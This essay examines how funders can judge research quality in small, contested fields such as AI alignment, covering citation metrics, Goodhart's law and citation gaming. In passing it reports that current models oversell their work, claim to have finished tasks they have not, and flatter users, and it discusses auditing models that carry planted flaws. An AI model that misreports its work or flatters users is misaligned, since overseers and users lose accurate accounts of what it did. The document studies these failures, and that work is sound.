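# Choosing research directions in small, contested fields where quality is hard to measure

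## Why good research is hard to recognise in a small, contested field

Researchers and funders have to choose research directions before anyone can know which will succeed. In a large, settled science, they can rely on a long record of results and the opinions of many independent specialists. AI alignment, which is research on making AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, has a shorter record and few experts, and they disagree about what would count as progress.

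Suppose two groups are competing for a funder's 10 million dollars, or for two years of a researcher's time. Each group represents a research direction, which is a line of work larger than one project, with its own question and approach. One group proposes to build tools for auditing AI models and to score each tool by how often it helps an investigator find a deliberately planted fault. The other proposes to develop a theory of how neural networks come to have goals, and expects no score to mean much until the theory exists. The auditors object that nothing could show the theory to be wrong, and the theorists reply that planted faults have little in common with real ones. Each group thinks the other's work is nearly worthless, and both know the subject far better than the funder does.

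What the funder would like to have is ground truth, an independent fact that settles whether a judgement or a result was right. No such fact exists on the day of the decision. Nobody can measure the value of research directly, so people fall back on proxies, which are things they can measure and hope will go along with it. A paper's citation count, for instance, is the number of later publications that refer to it. Peer review is the practice of having other specialists read a paper or a grant application and advise an editor or funder on whether to accept it. A proxy can work well for years and then fail once people have a reason to push it up. This is Goodhart's law: a measure that becomes a target tends to stop being a good measure. (The law has several variants, since a measure can come apart from its object in more than one way.)

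Many fields make progress despite poor proxies for quality because they have a working feedback loop, in which people try something, see the result and correct the next attempt. People disagree about how far alignment has one.

### Few judges and no common yardstick

Smallness and disagreement do different kinds of damage. Smallness comes first here because it is easier to see.

*Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an essay from about 2023, estimated that there were roughly 300 researchers improving AI capabilities for each one working on the safety of artificial general intelligence. That figure is out of date, but the people who judge alignment work still have close ties. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, draws on plans by the alignment researchers Jan Leike and Joshua Clymer and thanks both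 for reviewing the work. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, thanks nineteen people for comments, including Leike. It is reasonable for authors to show drafts to the people who know most, but this leaves funders with few people to ask for an outside opinion.

The same people also train and pay one another. MATS's *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* describes a fellowship that places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. A large share of newcomers therefore learn what good work looks like from someone who may later review theirs. MATS also funded *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), an interview study of what researchers in and around the field believe.

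The philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that alignment is a young field with few examples of good work and few experts who can give feedback. He is writing about training AI systems, but a grant committee has the same problem. It cannot check a referee's track record if only a handful of the projects that referee favoured have had time to succeed or fail.

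A field is contested when its members don't agree on what counts as progress. In *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, Sam Marks compares alignment with other parts of machine learning. People who design network architectures try to lower perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and people who work on performance try to raise throughput. Both groups know what they are trying to do and how to tell whether it is working. Marks then imagines an alignment researcher explaining her goal to a colleague. She agrees that it would be good to stop models from cheating on coding tasks, but she would hesitate to call a fix real progress if it didn't also reduce flattery of users. Her answer would depend on the details of the method.

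Researchers disagree about how well aligned current models are. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by an author at Anthropic, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned". In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, Ryan Greenblatt writes that models oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not. He sees this mostly on long, difficult tasks that are hard to check with a program, so part of the disagreement is about which tasks should count. Researchers also disagree about methods. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), a survey of 93 safety and ethics researchers with 17 interviews, found that those with technical backgrounds tend to value research on human subjects less and collaborate less across disciplines.

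Researchers broadly agree on some of the topics that need study. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) gathers these points of agreement, with contributions from dozens of researchers from universities, AI developers and governments. It helps a funder choose topics, but is much less help in choosing between two groups who work on the same topic and despise each other's approach.

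In a small, contested field, a panel's verdict depends on which camp its members belong to. The specialists best able to judge a direction have often staked their careers on it, and few independent groups are free to run the experiment that might settle the argument. Smallness would hardly matter if everyone agreed on how to measure quality. Disagreement does less harm in a big field, which can support rival schools with their own laboratories and referees and still have enough bystanders to notice who turns out to be right. Marks describes the outcome in small, contested fields as deference: a few thought leaders steer the field, their time becomes the bottleneck, and some of them must be wrong, since they disagree with each other.

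### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

Some parts of alignment research are no harder to judge than parts of any other science. Bowkis and colleagues separate these from the rest using Leike's distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, has clear criteria, so people can verify success and experts reliably agree on the answer. A task is fuzzy when it is hard to specify what makes an output good and reasonable experts may disagree. Deciding what a paper's results imply is an example. Tasks fall on a spectrum between the two. *Benchmarking Real Work*, a two-part series on evaluating AI capabilities, distinguishes two sources of fuzziness. The goal may be unclear, or it may be hard to check whether a clear goal has been achieved.

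Fuzziness alone does not always cause problems. Almost nobody can define what makes a picture a picture of a bus, yet people recognise buses easily. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks that are also hard to supervise, meaning that people systematically misjudge the output. Adding more judges does not fix this, because they all err in the same direction. In a footnote, they give steering a body of research and dividing resources among directions as another example of such a task. The funder's problem is therefore an example of this difficulty as well as a result of it.

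Their main argument starts from the central question in alignment research, which is whether a capable model, once in use, will take a harmful action that its developers did not intend. Nobody can safely test this by putting such a model where it could do serious harm, so researchers study stand-ins. They test models for honesty, look for warning signs in a network's internal activity, or build "model organisms", which are models with a deliberately planted flaw. Somebody must then judge what a result on the stand-in implies about the real case, and that judgement is fuzzy and hard to supervise. Later work would expose a bad judgement in other sciences, but here an over-optimistic one may lead a company to release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, their colleague Charlie Griffin says that what is missing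 is tasks with reasonably safe feedback from outcomes.

Errors also accumulate across papers. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that a model is safe but all rest on the same unproven view of how models work. To illustrate with invented numbers, if the odds that the model is unsafe start even and each paper halves them, ten independent papers bring them to 1 to 1,024, a probability of about 0.1 per cent. The shared view might, however, still have a 10 per cent chance of being false after all ten papers. If the papers provide no evidence when it is false, the risk is about 0.9 × 0.1 per cent plus 0.1 × 50 per cent, or roughly 5 per cent, some fifty times higher. A small field whose members learned their methods from one another is likely to produce papers that share an unproven assumption in this way.

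Bowkis and colleagues wrote all this about a plan to hand alignment research over to AI agents, whose mistakes they expect to be harder to catch than human ones. They say that human research contains such errors too, and the steps about stand-ins and missing feedback apply whoever does the work. However, they give an argument and don't measure how often errors go undetected. The argument is also weaker for today's systems than for later ones. Models already in use do misbehave, and developers notice and respond. Marks mentions a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI rolled back for flattering users. Bowkis and colleagues accept that misalignment in current models is often easy to catch. The problem arises in moving from those models to ones more capable than the people checking them.

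### Sub-goals with a score

Leike replies that much of the field has already made its progress measurable, and his *Alignment is not solved* lists several examples. One is automated auditing, in which an AI agent tries to provoke a model into misbehaving and a separate model judges the transcript. He calls this very imperfect but still the best alignment metric available, and by that metric Anthropic's models improved a good deal over six months of 2025. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also says that models have become more aligned on multiple measures, but adds that the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes.

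The most direct answer to Bowkis and colleagues is an experiment. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, picked ten failures, such as deception and flattery, for which public benchmarks exist, and set AI agents to find training methods that reduce them. They scored a method on each benchmark by the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed:

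closed fraction = (score − baseline) / (optimum − baseline)

A model that starts at 60 per cent and reaches 80 has closed half the gap to 100 per cent. The team then took the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero overall if even one benchmark score did not improve. For all ten failures, the top method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents never saw. Methods tuned to a single benchmark did not carry over in this way, which matters when judging a research direction that reports success on only one test.

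In a side result, the team started 30 runs from ideas by experienced human researchers and let the agents choose their own starting point in 30 others. The two sets reached similar scores. When a trial takes half an hour and produces a score, a poor starting point may matter little because later trials can correct it, but a person with two years and no score can't rely on that correction.

The paper version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), concedes that its benchmarks are only proxies for misalignment in real use and that the results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. Leike reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks after much of a year's effort. So the reply works for part of the field. Carlsmith draws the boundary sensibly. A lot of alignment work looks like normal science, which people have a good record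 of evaluating. The more conceptual work depends on "just thinking about it", as philosophy does, and the record of consensus there is much weaker.

Marks wants auditing researchers to adopt one progress metric, the success rate of an auditing agent on standard test models. A commenter whom other readers call Richard objects that great advances bring new concepts that no existing metric could have ranked, and that a bad metric is worse than none because it misleads people. Marks agrees with him about bad metrics, but they disagree about whether this is one. Marks admits that when he wrote, there was only one high-quality test model for open-ended audits. Richard's historical argument is persuasive about revolutions in physics, but it is less useful to a funder who must decide this year. Another commenter points out that where results are hard to verify, people who give up on metrics end up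 relying on one another's opinions.

### How fast reality answers

Performance engineers can correct mistaken beliefs about as quickly as anyone, sometimes within an afternoon, because they can change a program, run it and measure its speed. In psychology, mistaken beliefs can last for years, because a single study rarely verifies a hypothesis with much confidence. Bowkis and colleagues cite psychology as a field where trial and error corrects mistakes less effectively than in physics. Physicists are no wiser as individuals. In the nineteenth century they widely accepted the aether, a supposed medium for light waves, with little evidence, until Michelson and Morley's experiments of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 forced them to give it up. But Michelson and Morley could get an unwelcome result without hurting anyone. In alignment, benchmark work is fairly close to performance engineering.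 Claims about models much more capable than today's are harder to correct than claims in psychology, where researchers can at least repeat a doubtful experiment safely.

### Four questions to ask of a signal

No signal of research quality is ground truth, so the practical approach is to ask the same questions about each one, whether it is a citation count, a referee's score or a benchmark result.

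A reader of Marks's essay remarked that they would hesitate to conclude from a passed audit that a new model is aligned, even if the audit had found the planted fault every time. The audit measures skill at finding planted faults, and separate evidence is needed to show that this skill extends to natural ones.

Measures of research quality are noisy, so another judge or another run might give a different answer. When safety researchers compared research proposals in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), their agreement before discussion was 53 per cent. Noise also inflates the top score when many candidates are compared. Chen and colleagues warn that their best method's score is partly luck because it came top of roughly 150, and the same holds for the best-rated application in a large pile.

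Marks complains that a project gets only one clear verdict, which comes when the paper is out and people react to it. For a researcher with two years of funding, that may be after the money has run out. A funder who expects to make grants for a decade can wait for slower evidence, so the two may reasonably rely on different signals.

How easily someone can fake a signal of research quality depends partly on how the signal is designed. Chen and colleagues kept the test examples out of the agents' reach and fixed each method's written description before anyone saw its result, so nobody could fit the explanation to the outcome. Most of the signals that funders use have no comparable safeguards.

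## What a citation count can and cannot tell you

Citation counts are easy to obtain, and research evaluators use them heavily. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (Thelwall and Yang, 2025) mentions a survey of 3,827 researchers in which 55 per cent said their evaluators relied entirely or mostly on numerical indicators, many of which come from citations.

Judging a paper by its citations assumes that later authors cited it because they used something in it, such as a method or a finding. *Citation accuracy, citation noise, and citation bias* (Bornmann and Leibel, 2025) calls this knowledge flow and reviews the evidence on how often it happens. In one survey it describes, 9,380 authors answered questions about 17,154 citations in their papers, and 54 per cent of those citations had little or no influence on the authors. People also cite to fill in background,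 to borrow authority for a claim, to criticise, or to please a colleague. Some copy references from other papers without reading the cited work. Most studies of citation errors find that 10 to 20 per cent of citations are faulty, either because the reference is wrong or because the cited work doesn't support the claim it is cited for.

Some of these errors are bias, which pushes counts in one direction. For example, medical researchers prefer to cite statistically significant results. The rest is noise, meaning variation in what different authors choose to cite. Bornmann and Leibel illustrate both with an invented example in which ten papers could each cite any of five earlier ones. The total is nearly right, at 23 citations instead of 26, but the ranking is wrong. The most cited paper has 7 citations when it should have 5, while the paper that all ten should have cited has only 6.

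### Adjusting for field and year

Biologists cite more than mathematicians, and old papers have had longer to collect citations than new ones. Analysts therefore compare a paper with others from its own field and year. Thelwall, Kousha and colleagues (2022), in *In which fields are citations indicators of research quality?*, use this formula:

score = ln(1 + citations) / average of ln(1 + citations) over all papers in the same field and year

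A score of 1 is average. The logarithm stops a single paper with thousands of citations from dominating the average. For example, a paper with 40 citations would score 3.71 / 2, or 1.86, if the average logarithm for its field and year were 2.

Suppose this field published only 30 papers that year, and the database mistakenly adds six from a busier neighboring subject, each with 200 citations. The average logarithm rises to 2.55 and the paper's score drops from 1.86 to 1.46, although its own citation count hasn't changed. In a field of 3,000 papers, the same six would lower the score only to 1.85. Databases do misfile papers this way. Thelwall and colleagues mention a large acoustics journal that Scopus, a major citation database, classes partly under arts and humanities, where its well-cited engineering papers lower the scores of actual humanities research.

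Percentile rankings are also unreliable in a small field. The top tenth of 30 papers is three papers, and one or two citations may separate the third from the fourth.

### How well counts agree with experts

The strongest evidence in favour of citations comes from the Research Excellence Framework, a national assessment the UK uses to distribute about £2 billion of research money a year. In the 2021 round, more than 1,000 experts graded 185,594 pieces of work from one to four stars for originality, significance and rigour. Two experts scored each piece separately and then agreed on a grade, which a wider panel discussed. Thelwall and colleagues obtained provisional grades before the organisers deleted them, and compared the grades with adjusted citation scores for 87,739 journal articles.

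In all 34 subject groups, articles with more citations tended to have better grades. The correlation, which is 0 when two rankings are unrelated and 1 when they are identical, was 0.57 in chemistry, 0.35 in mathematics and 0.02 in the subject where it was weakest. If grades and citations both followed bell curves, the more cited of two random articles would be the better one about 70 per cent of the time in chemistry and 62 per cent in mathematics, compared with 50 per cent by chance. No number of citations guaranteed quality, since some of the 25 most cited articles in every subject missed the top grade.

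The grades are rough, since each assessor had about 370 pieces to score in a year, and this probably makes citations look worse than they are. But 11 of the 34 panels could consult citation data when two assessors disagreed, which would have the opposite effect. Universities also submitted only their best work, so the figures may not hold for ordinary papers.

Citations track quality better across large groups of papers because much of the noise cancels out. Earlier studies that compared whole British departments found correlations of 0.9 in psychology and 0.8 in music. A funder comparing two alignment groups with eight papers each gets little of this benefit. The funder also couldn't learn how well citations track quality in alignment by grading a few dozen papers. With 30 papers and an observed correlation of 0.35, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.63, so citations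 could be useless or a better guide than they are in chemistry.

Still, a funder can look up citations in an afternoon, whereas the UK's 2014 assessment cost an estimated £240 million to administer. ChatGPT now offers a cheap alternative to citations. Thelwall and Yang report that, in most fields, its quality scores agree with an indicator of expert judgement better than citation rates do, and that the scores don't require a wait of several years. However, the indicator is the average grade of a whole department, and ChatGPT is given only an article's title and abstract.

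### Citations as a check on a panel

A citation count doesn't come from a committee, so it can act as a check on a committee's favouritism. Sajindra and Ó Colgáin (2026), in *Tracking High-Impact Researchers Through Highly Cited Tails*, compared citation counts with committee judgements in Ireland. They took papers from 2022 to 2025 with a first or corresponding author in the country, sorted them into about 330 subjects and kept the top tenth by citations in each. Because most papers belong to several subjects, about a quarter of all papers qualified. Every Irish co-author received full credit, so a researcher's yearly score is roughly the number of their papers that qualified.

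Among people who scored more than 1 in 2022, the median score stayed above zero for the next three years, but among those who scored exactly 1, it fell to zero the following year. Several well-cited papers in a year are a fair sign that someone will write more of them, while a single one may be due to luck or a good collaborator.

Sajindra and Ó Colgáin then looked up 352 researchers whom panels had chosen for grants from Research Ireland, the national funder. In each year only about a third of those still publishing in Ireland had any score, so the median was zero. The 110 Irish winners of grants from the European Research Council, whose judges are international specialists, scored somewhat higher, though the median was clearly above zero only for the 21 holders of its senior grants.

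Sajindra and Ó Colgáin propose that funders screen applicants by citations before a panel reads their plans. Their data show that panels and citations pick different people, but not which choice is better. They selected one group for its citations and then compared its citations with those of the panels' choices, though the panels weren't trying to pick the most cited people. Giving every co-author full credit for a paper's citations also favors the heads of large groups. A more modest use of citation data is easier to defend. If a panel keeps funding people whose work nobody outside its own circle uses, the funder should ask why, though it has to know who cites the work to notice the pattern.

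### Popular papers and sound papers

Experts in the UK exercise graded both significance and rigour, and citations reflect significance better than rigour. Repeating a study to see whether its result holds, known as replication, separately tests its soundness. *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones* (Serra-Garcia and Gneezy, 2021) covers 80 papers from three projects that repeated experiments from leading psychology and economics journals and from *Nature* and *Science*. A paper counted as replicated if the repeat found a statistically significant effect in the same direction.

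The papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than the papers that replicated, or about 16 more a year. The gap did not close when the failures became public. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy read a large sample of the later citations and found that only 12 per cent acknowledged the failure. Yet specialists who bet on the outcomes beforehand had predicted fairly well which papers would fail.

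They suggest that reviewers accept weaker evidence when a result is more interesting, but they could not test this because they had no data on the papers that journals rejected. If they are right, the gap comes partly from selection. A dull paper gets into *Science* only if it is solid, while an exciting one may get in even if it is not. The exciting papers in the journal will then be less sound on average, even if excitement and soundness are unrelated in research at large.

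Other results are milder. In the psychology project alone, the gap was small and not statistically significant, and the simulation study *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* also found that citations in psychology do not predict replication in either direction. Clark, Connor and Isch (2023), in *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology*, followed 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that the published failure was associated with an average fall of 14 per cent in citations. This correction is weak. Retraction, where a journal formally withdraws a paper, has a much stronger effect and cuts citations to less than half in the following years, according to *Self-correction in science*. These studies don't show that popular papers are usually wrong, but they suggest that a funder in these fields learns almost nothing from a citation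 count about whether a result will hold up.

### Slow recognition of new ideas

Citations also arrive late, and later still for unusual work. Wang, Veugelers and Stephan (2016), in *Bias against novelty in science*, followed 1,056,936 articles from 2001 for 14 years. They measured an article's novelty by the pairs of journals it cited that no earlier paper had cited together, weighted by how distant the two journals were. Only 11 per cent of articles had any new pair. They called the top 1 per cent of articles in each field highly novel.

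Over the full 14 years, a highly novel article had 40 per cent higher odds than a comparable conventional one of being among the 1 per cent most cited in its field and year. The absolute difference is small, since a 1 in 100 chance becomes about 1.4 in 100. In the first three years, however, highly novel articles were less likely than conventional ones to be near the top, and they pulled ahead only from the fourth year. Moderately novel articles took at least nine years to show a clear advantage. A funder who decides on a renewal after two or three years is therefore relying on citations when they are most biased against new ideas.

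Sajindra and Ó Colgáin reply in effect that papers noticed only after decades are very rare, around 0.01 per cent, so a paper that starts slowly will probably stay obscure. Both findings can be true, because most neglected papers deserve little attention and the few exceptions are more common among novel ones. The measure of novelty is also narrow, because a new argument that cites familiar journals, or none, would not count as novel.

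### What is different in alignment

Citation databases often leave out work that appears outside journals. Alignment researchers publish many of their arguments as forum posts and online essays, such as Marks's proposal for an auditing metric and Leike's *Alignment is not solved*. A database that covers only journals and conference proceedings omits an essay like these along with every citation to it from other essays, so an argument that most of the field has read can have a citation count near zero.

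Even conference papers can be hard to classify by subject. In one year of the Irish data, about 700 of some 10,000 papers matched no subject category at first, and most of these came from computer science conferences. Sajindra and Ó Colgáin had to assign most of them to categories one conference at a time.

Citation counts can also be too high for a funder's purpose. For example, safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers, and companies adopted it because it made chatbots more useful. A paper on a better shopping assistant that cites the original work adds as much to the count as a paper on whether the technique makes models honest, but a funder who cares about safety would want to count only the second. Wang and colleagues found that novel papers are more likely than conventional ones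 to become highly cited in other fields, but not necessarily in their own. Many citations from product teams could therefore also mean that an idea is good and its own field has not taken it up, and the total doesn't show which is the case.

A valuable study can also receive few citations. Thelwall and Yang point out that a study can be valuable because it ends a line of enquiry, which leaves little reason to cite it. An audit that persuades a company to delay a release might never lead to another paper.

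### Auditing a count

In a small field, a funder can read the citations. An invented field of 150 authors has two papers from the same year, paper A with 40 citations and paper B with 18. Adjusting for field and year cannot change their order, since it divides both counts by the same average.

| | Paper A | Paper B |
|---|---|---|
| Citations in the database | 40 | 18 |
| From the authors' own group | 22 | 0 |
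| Passing mentions by other groups | 8 | 3 |
| Other groups that used or tested the work | 10 | 15 |

Excluding the group's own citations reduces paper A's count from 40 to 18, the same as B's. The group may have had good reason to build on its own work, but these citations only show that it thinks well of that work, which the funder already knew. Excluding passing mentions as well puts B ahead, 15 to 10. This last step requires reading B's citations as closely as A's. If 9 of B's 18 had been passing mentions, A would have led 10 to 9.

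In a large field, 22 citations from one's own group might make little difference among a thousand others, but here they are more than half the total. A small field also makes it harder to decide who counts as independent. If the rule excludes everyone who has shared a mentor or an employer with the authors, there may be nobody left, so it is best to choose the rule before counting. This kind of audit won't reliably catch bought or traded citations.

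A funder or researcher can do the whole exercise in an hour or two per paper:

1. Check the paper's age. In the first three years, a low count is weak evidence against it, especially if the idea is unusual.
2. Search for the title on the open web and on the field's forums, since the database may have missed both the work and the people discussing it.
3. Set aside citations from the authors' own group, and note how many separate groups remain.
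4. Read the sentence around each remaining citation, or around 20 picked at random if there are many. Keep those where someone used, tested or seriously disputed the work, and note whether they did so for safety or for a product.
5. Look separately for attempts to repeat the result, because most people who cite a failed study don't mention the failure.
6. Compare what is left with two or three papers on the same question from the same year, after treating them in the same way.

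## What happens to research metrics once they are rewarded

The citations a paper receives reflect choices that other authors made for their own reasons. If a funder gives money to the most-cited researchers, and researchers know it, some will change what they cite. Goodhart's law predicts that citations will then become a worse measure, but this can happen in several ways, and a remedy for one may do nothing about another.

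### Four variants of Goodhart's law

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) describe four variants of the Goodhart effect. They define the effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimising the proxy (selecting or pushing for high scores on it).

In the regressional variant, the proxy is the goal plus random noise, so anyone who selects the highest scores also selects for noise. The most cited of 100 research groups, for example, is probably both good and lucky. This happens with every imperfect measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of reasoning agents, treats this variant as the easiest to counter, because one can estimate how much of a high score is noise and discount it. This gives a funder a realistic estimate of the winner's quality, but it doesn't change who wins if all the scores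 are equally noisy.

The extremal variant arises when selection pushes the proxy into a range where its old relationship to quality no longer holds. Among researchers who publish one to five papers a year, the more productive may well be better. But a funder can infer little from this about someone who publishes 100 a year, who may be signing papers that other people wrote.

In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, the person who relies on a proxy breaks its link with the goal by intervening on it. If good groups tend to release their code, a funder might pay engineers to release everyone's. The code may be useful, but releasing it no longer shows which groups are good. Safety benchmarks have a similar problem if their scores rise whenever developers make a model generally more capable.

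The adversarial variant involves a second party with goals of its own. For example, a researcher who knows that the funder counts citations might buy some. Rewarding a metric encourages this variant in particular, and it can make the other three worse.

### The arithmetic of selection

A simple calculation shows how much damage a few inflated scores can do. Suppose that research value and its proxy both follow bell curves with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the correlation between them is r. If a funder picks the candidate with the highest proxy score, then

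expected value of the winner = r × expected highest score among n candidates

Among 100 candidates, the highest score is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If scores correlate with value at r = 0.3, slightly below the 0.35 that Thelwall and colleagues found for citations in mathematics, the top scorer's expected value is 0.3 × 2.51, or 0.75, standard deviations above the mean. A random pick's expected value is the mean, so even this weak proxy is worth having.

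If 10 of the 100 raise their scores by 2 standard deviations without improving their research, one of them wins 93 per cent of the time, and the winner's expected value falls to 0.51. It stays above zero because the funder is mostly choosing among those ten, and the highest score among them still carries some information.

| Candidates | Of whom inflate | Chance that an inflater wins | Expected value of the winner |
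|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | – | 0.75 |
| 100 | 1 | 32% | 0.62 |
| 100 | 10 | 93% | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0 | – | 0.46 |
| 10 | 1 | 67% | 0.27 |

The same trick works about twice as often against nine honest rivals as against 99, because a large pool usually contains someone whose honest score is very high.

The calculation assumes that the funder picks one winner and can't tell who has inflated their metrics, and that those who inflate are neither better nor worse researchers than the rest. If weaker researchers are more tempted to inflate, the funder loses more. If everyone inflates by the same amount, the ranking doesn't change and the only loss is the time spent inflating.

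*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) compares different distributions of the gap between a proxy and its goal. When the gap follows a bell curve, the Goodhart effect is weak. When very large gaps are much more common than very large differences in true value, the correlation between proxy and goal can turn negative among the top scores, so the highest scorers are worse than those just below them. Citation fraud can produce such gaps, since some researchers have acquired thousands of citations in a year.

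### Did the reward cause the change?

*Over-Optimization of Academic Publishing Metrics* (Fire and Guestrin, 2018) draws on records of more than 120 million papers. Among papers with at least five references, the average number of authors rose from 1.41 in 1900 to 4.51 in 2014. The average length of a paper fell from 14.4 pages in 1950 to 8.4 in 2014, while the share of papers that cited their own authors' earlier work rose from 3.67 to 8.29 per cent. Researchers who started in 1950 published an average of 1.55 papers in their first ten years, compared with 4.05 for those who started in 2000.

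One would expect this if researchers were chasing publication and citation counts, and Fire and Guestrin conclude that Goodhart's law is at work. But their data show only a trend, which could have other causes. Experiments have also grown larger, email has made it easier to work with people abroad, and search engines have made it easier to find papers to cite. To separate these causes, Fire and Guestrin would have needed a comparison group whose members gained nothing from higher counts.

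Italy offers something closer to an experiment. A 2010 law reorganised its universities, and from 2012 anyone who wanted to become a professor needed a national qualification. In the sciences, candidates had to pass two of three thresholds, for number of articles, number of citations and h-index (the largest number h such that a person has h papers with at least h citations each). At first, the thresholds were the median scores of people already in the post. Candidates' citations of their own work counted towards their scores.

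Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for the effect on a whole country. They wanted to catch citation clubs, whose members agree to cite one another, as well as people who cite themselves, so they used a measure that covers both:

inwardness = citations from papers with an author in the same country / all citations × 100

Some inwardness is normal, and it was rising slowly everywhere. Between 2000 and 2008, Italy's inwardness rose by 1.82 percentage points, compared with an average of 1.18 in the ten other G10 countries. Between 2008 and 2016, it rose by 8.29 points in Italy and an average of 3.55 in the others. Italy's inwardness reached 30.73 per cent, the highest in Europe. If its rise had sped up only as much as the others', it would have ended about 4 points lower. Italy had the steepest rise of the eleven countries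 in 23 of 27 research fields.

The acceleration began around 2010, slightly before the new rules. Baccini and colleagues explain this timing by noting that a citation made in 2012 raises the score of an older paper, so a change in habits shows up in the figures for earlier years. More collaboration with foreign researchers would also raise inwardness, because a joint paper counts for both countries, but Italian collaboration showed no unusual increase. They can't directly rule out that Italian researchers moved into narrower specialities, but it would be odd if researchers in most fields had done so at the same moment and only in Italy.

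*The false myth of the rise in self-citations* (2019) disputes that Italians began citing themselves more, and credits the evaluations with raising the impact of Italian research. Inwardness could rise even if self-citation did not, because it also counts citations between colleagues who never write together. But Baccini and colleagues describe another study, by Seeber and colleagues, which compared researchers within Italy and found that in four research areas, those who needed the qualification cited themselves significantly more after 2010. Together, these comparisons make a good case that the reward caused the change, although the rules were not randomly assigned and other parts of the reform arrived at the same time.

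### Citations for sale

Researchers can also buy citations from strangers. For *Google Scholar is manipulatable* (2024), Ibrahim, Liu and colleagues emailed more than 30,000 academics at ten leading universities to ask how they judge candidates for jobs and promotion. Only 574 replied. Most of them said they consider citations, and over 60 per cent of those who do said they get their figures from Google Scholar, a free search engine that shows a running citation total for each researcher. The team then collected about 1.6 million Google Scholar profiles.

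The team looked for profiles with sudden jumps in citations and compared five of the strangest with researchers of similar age, field and output. In their best year, the suspicious authors' citation counts were 96 per cent lower in Scopus, which selects the journals it covers, than in Google Scholar. The comparison group's counts were 43 per cent lower. One scientist received 2,025 citations in a single year from just 45 papers, each of which cited the scientist's work 45 times.

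Ibrahim and colleagues then invented a researcher and had ChatGPT write 20 papers on fake news for him, all citing one another. They posted the papers on preprint servers, where authors can share work without peer review. Google Scholar credited the invented researcher with 380 citations, which made him its 36th most cited scientist on fake news. Some of the references were to papers that did not exist, and Google Scholar listed these too and counted the citations to them. When one server deleted the fake papers, the citations stayed. Finally, the team bought 50 more citations from a company that advertised a citation "booster". These citations appeared in five papers, four of which were in the same special issue of a chemistry journal.

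This proves that citations are for sale, but it doesn't show how many people buy them. The team found the 1.6 million profiles by following links between co-authors, starting from two of its own members, so they are not a random sample. The loophole has existed since at least 2012, when *Manipulating Google Scholar Citations and Google Scholar Metrics* described how a few fake documents raised one real researcher's citation total from 862 to 1,297.

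Some bought citations are easy to spot. Of the 50 papers that cited the five suspicious authors most heavily, 18 listed the author's work in the bibliography but never mentioned it in the text. A funder could find these by looking for each citation in the text. Traded citations between colleagues are much harder to detect because they usually appear in a relevant place.

Automatic screening has relied partly on "tortured phrases", which appear when software rewords a text to disguise copying. In *Fraudulent Publishing in the Mathematical Sciences*, Agricola, Heller and colleagues (2025) list examples from real papers, including "fluffy rationale" for "fuzzy logic". They expect such clues to become less useful as language models improve, and fake papers to become cheaper to produce. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) calls for mathematical organisations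 to lead in writing rules on authorship, attribution and disclosure of AI use. Honest authors will probably follow such rules, but people who sell citations have no reason to.

Google Scholar covers some of the alignment work that journal databases miss, but it will also count almost anything that somebody puts online.

### Why small fields are easiest to distort

Clarivate, the company that runs the citation database Web of Science, publishes an annual list of highly cited researchers. Universities want their staff on it because the list helps determine their place in the Shanghai ranking. In November 2023, Clarivate dropped mathematics from the list. It explained that mathematicians work in many small specialities and publish and cite relatively little, so small increases in either distort the analysis. Clarivate said this left the field "more vulnerable to strategies to optimize status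 and rewards".

In a report for the International Mathematical Union and its counterpart for applied mathematics, Agricola and colleagues agree with that explanation and describe Edward Dunne's study of the 89 mathematicians on the 2019 list. None of them worked mainly in algebra or geometry, and only five had won any of 29 major prizes, which had gone to 636 people in total. A medical university in Taiwan with no mathematics programme had eleven names on the list, more than any other university. The median self-citation rate on the list was 12.91 per cent, compared with 6.87 per cent for the thousand most cited authors in a database that mathematicians curate.

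The shortage of prizewinners is weak evidence of gaming by itself, because prize committees have their own preferences and may neglect applied subjects. It is harder to explain without gaming how a university that doesn't teach mathematics has eleven highly cited mathematicians.

Cheating is easier in a small field. Raising a score by 2 standard deviations, as inflaters did in the earlier calculation, might take ten extra citations in a field where most papers get between 5 and 15, and hundreds in a large biomedical field. The company that Ibrahim and colleagues dealt with placed 50 citations in five papers. *Fraudulent Publishing in Mathematics* (2025), a European follow-up, also mentions special issues with little real review, and editors who accept a paper and then press its authors to add citations. A few such editors could change the rankings in a small speciality.

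Alignment researchers don't need a broker to gain ten citations. Two or three friendly groups could supply them in a year, and might do so without any agreement, because people tend to cite colleagues whose work they know.

### How poor methods spread without cheating

Metrics can lower the quality of research even when everyone is honest. *The Natural Selection of Bad Science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) describes a computer model of 100 laboratories in which nobody cheats or thinks about incentives.

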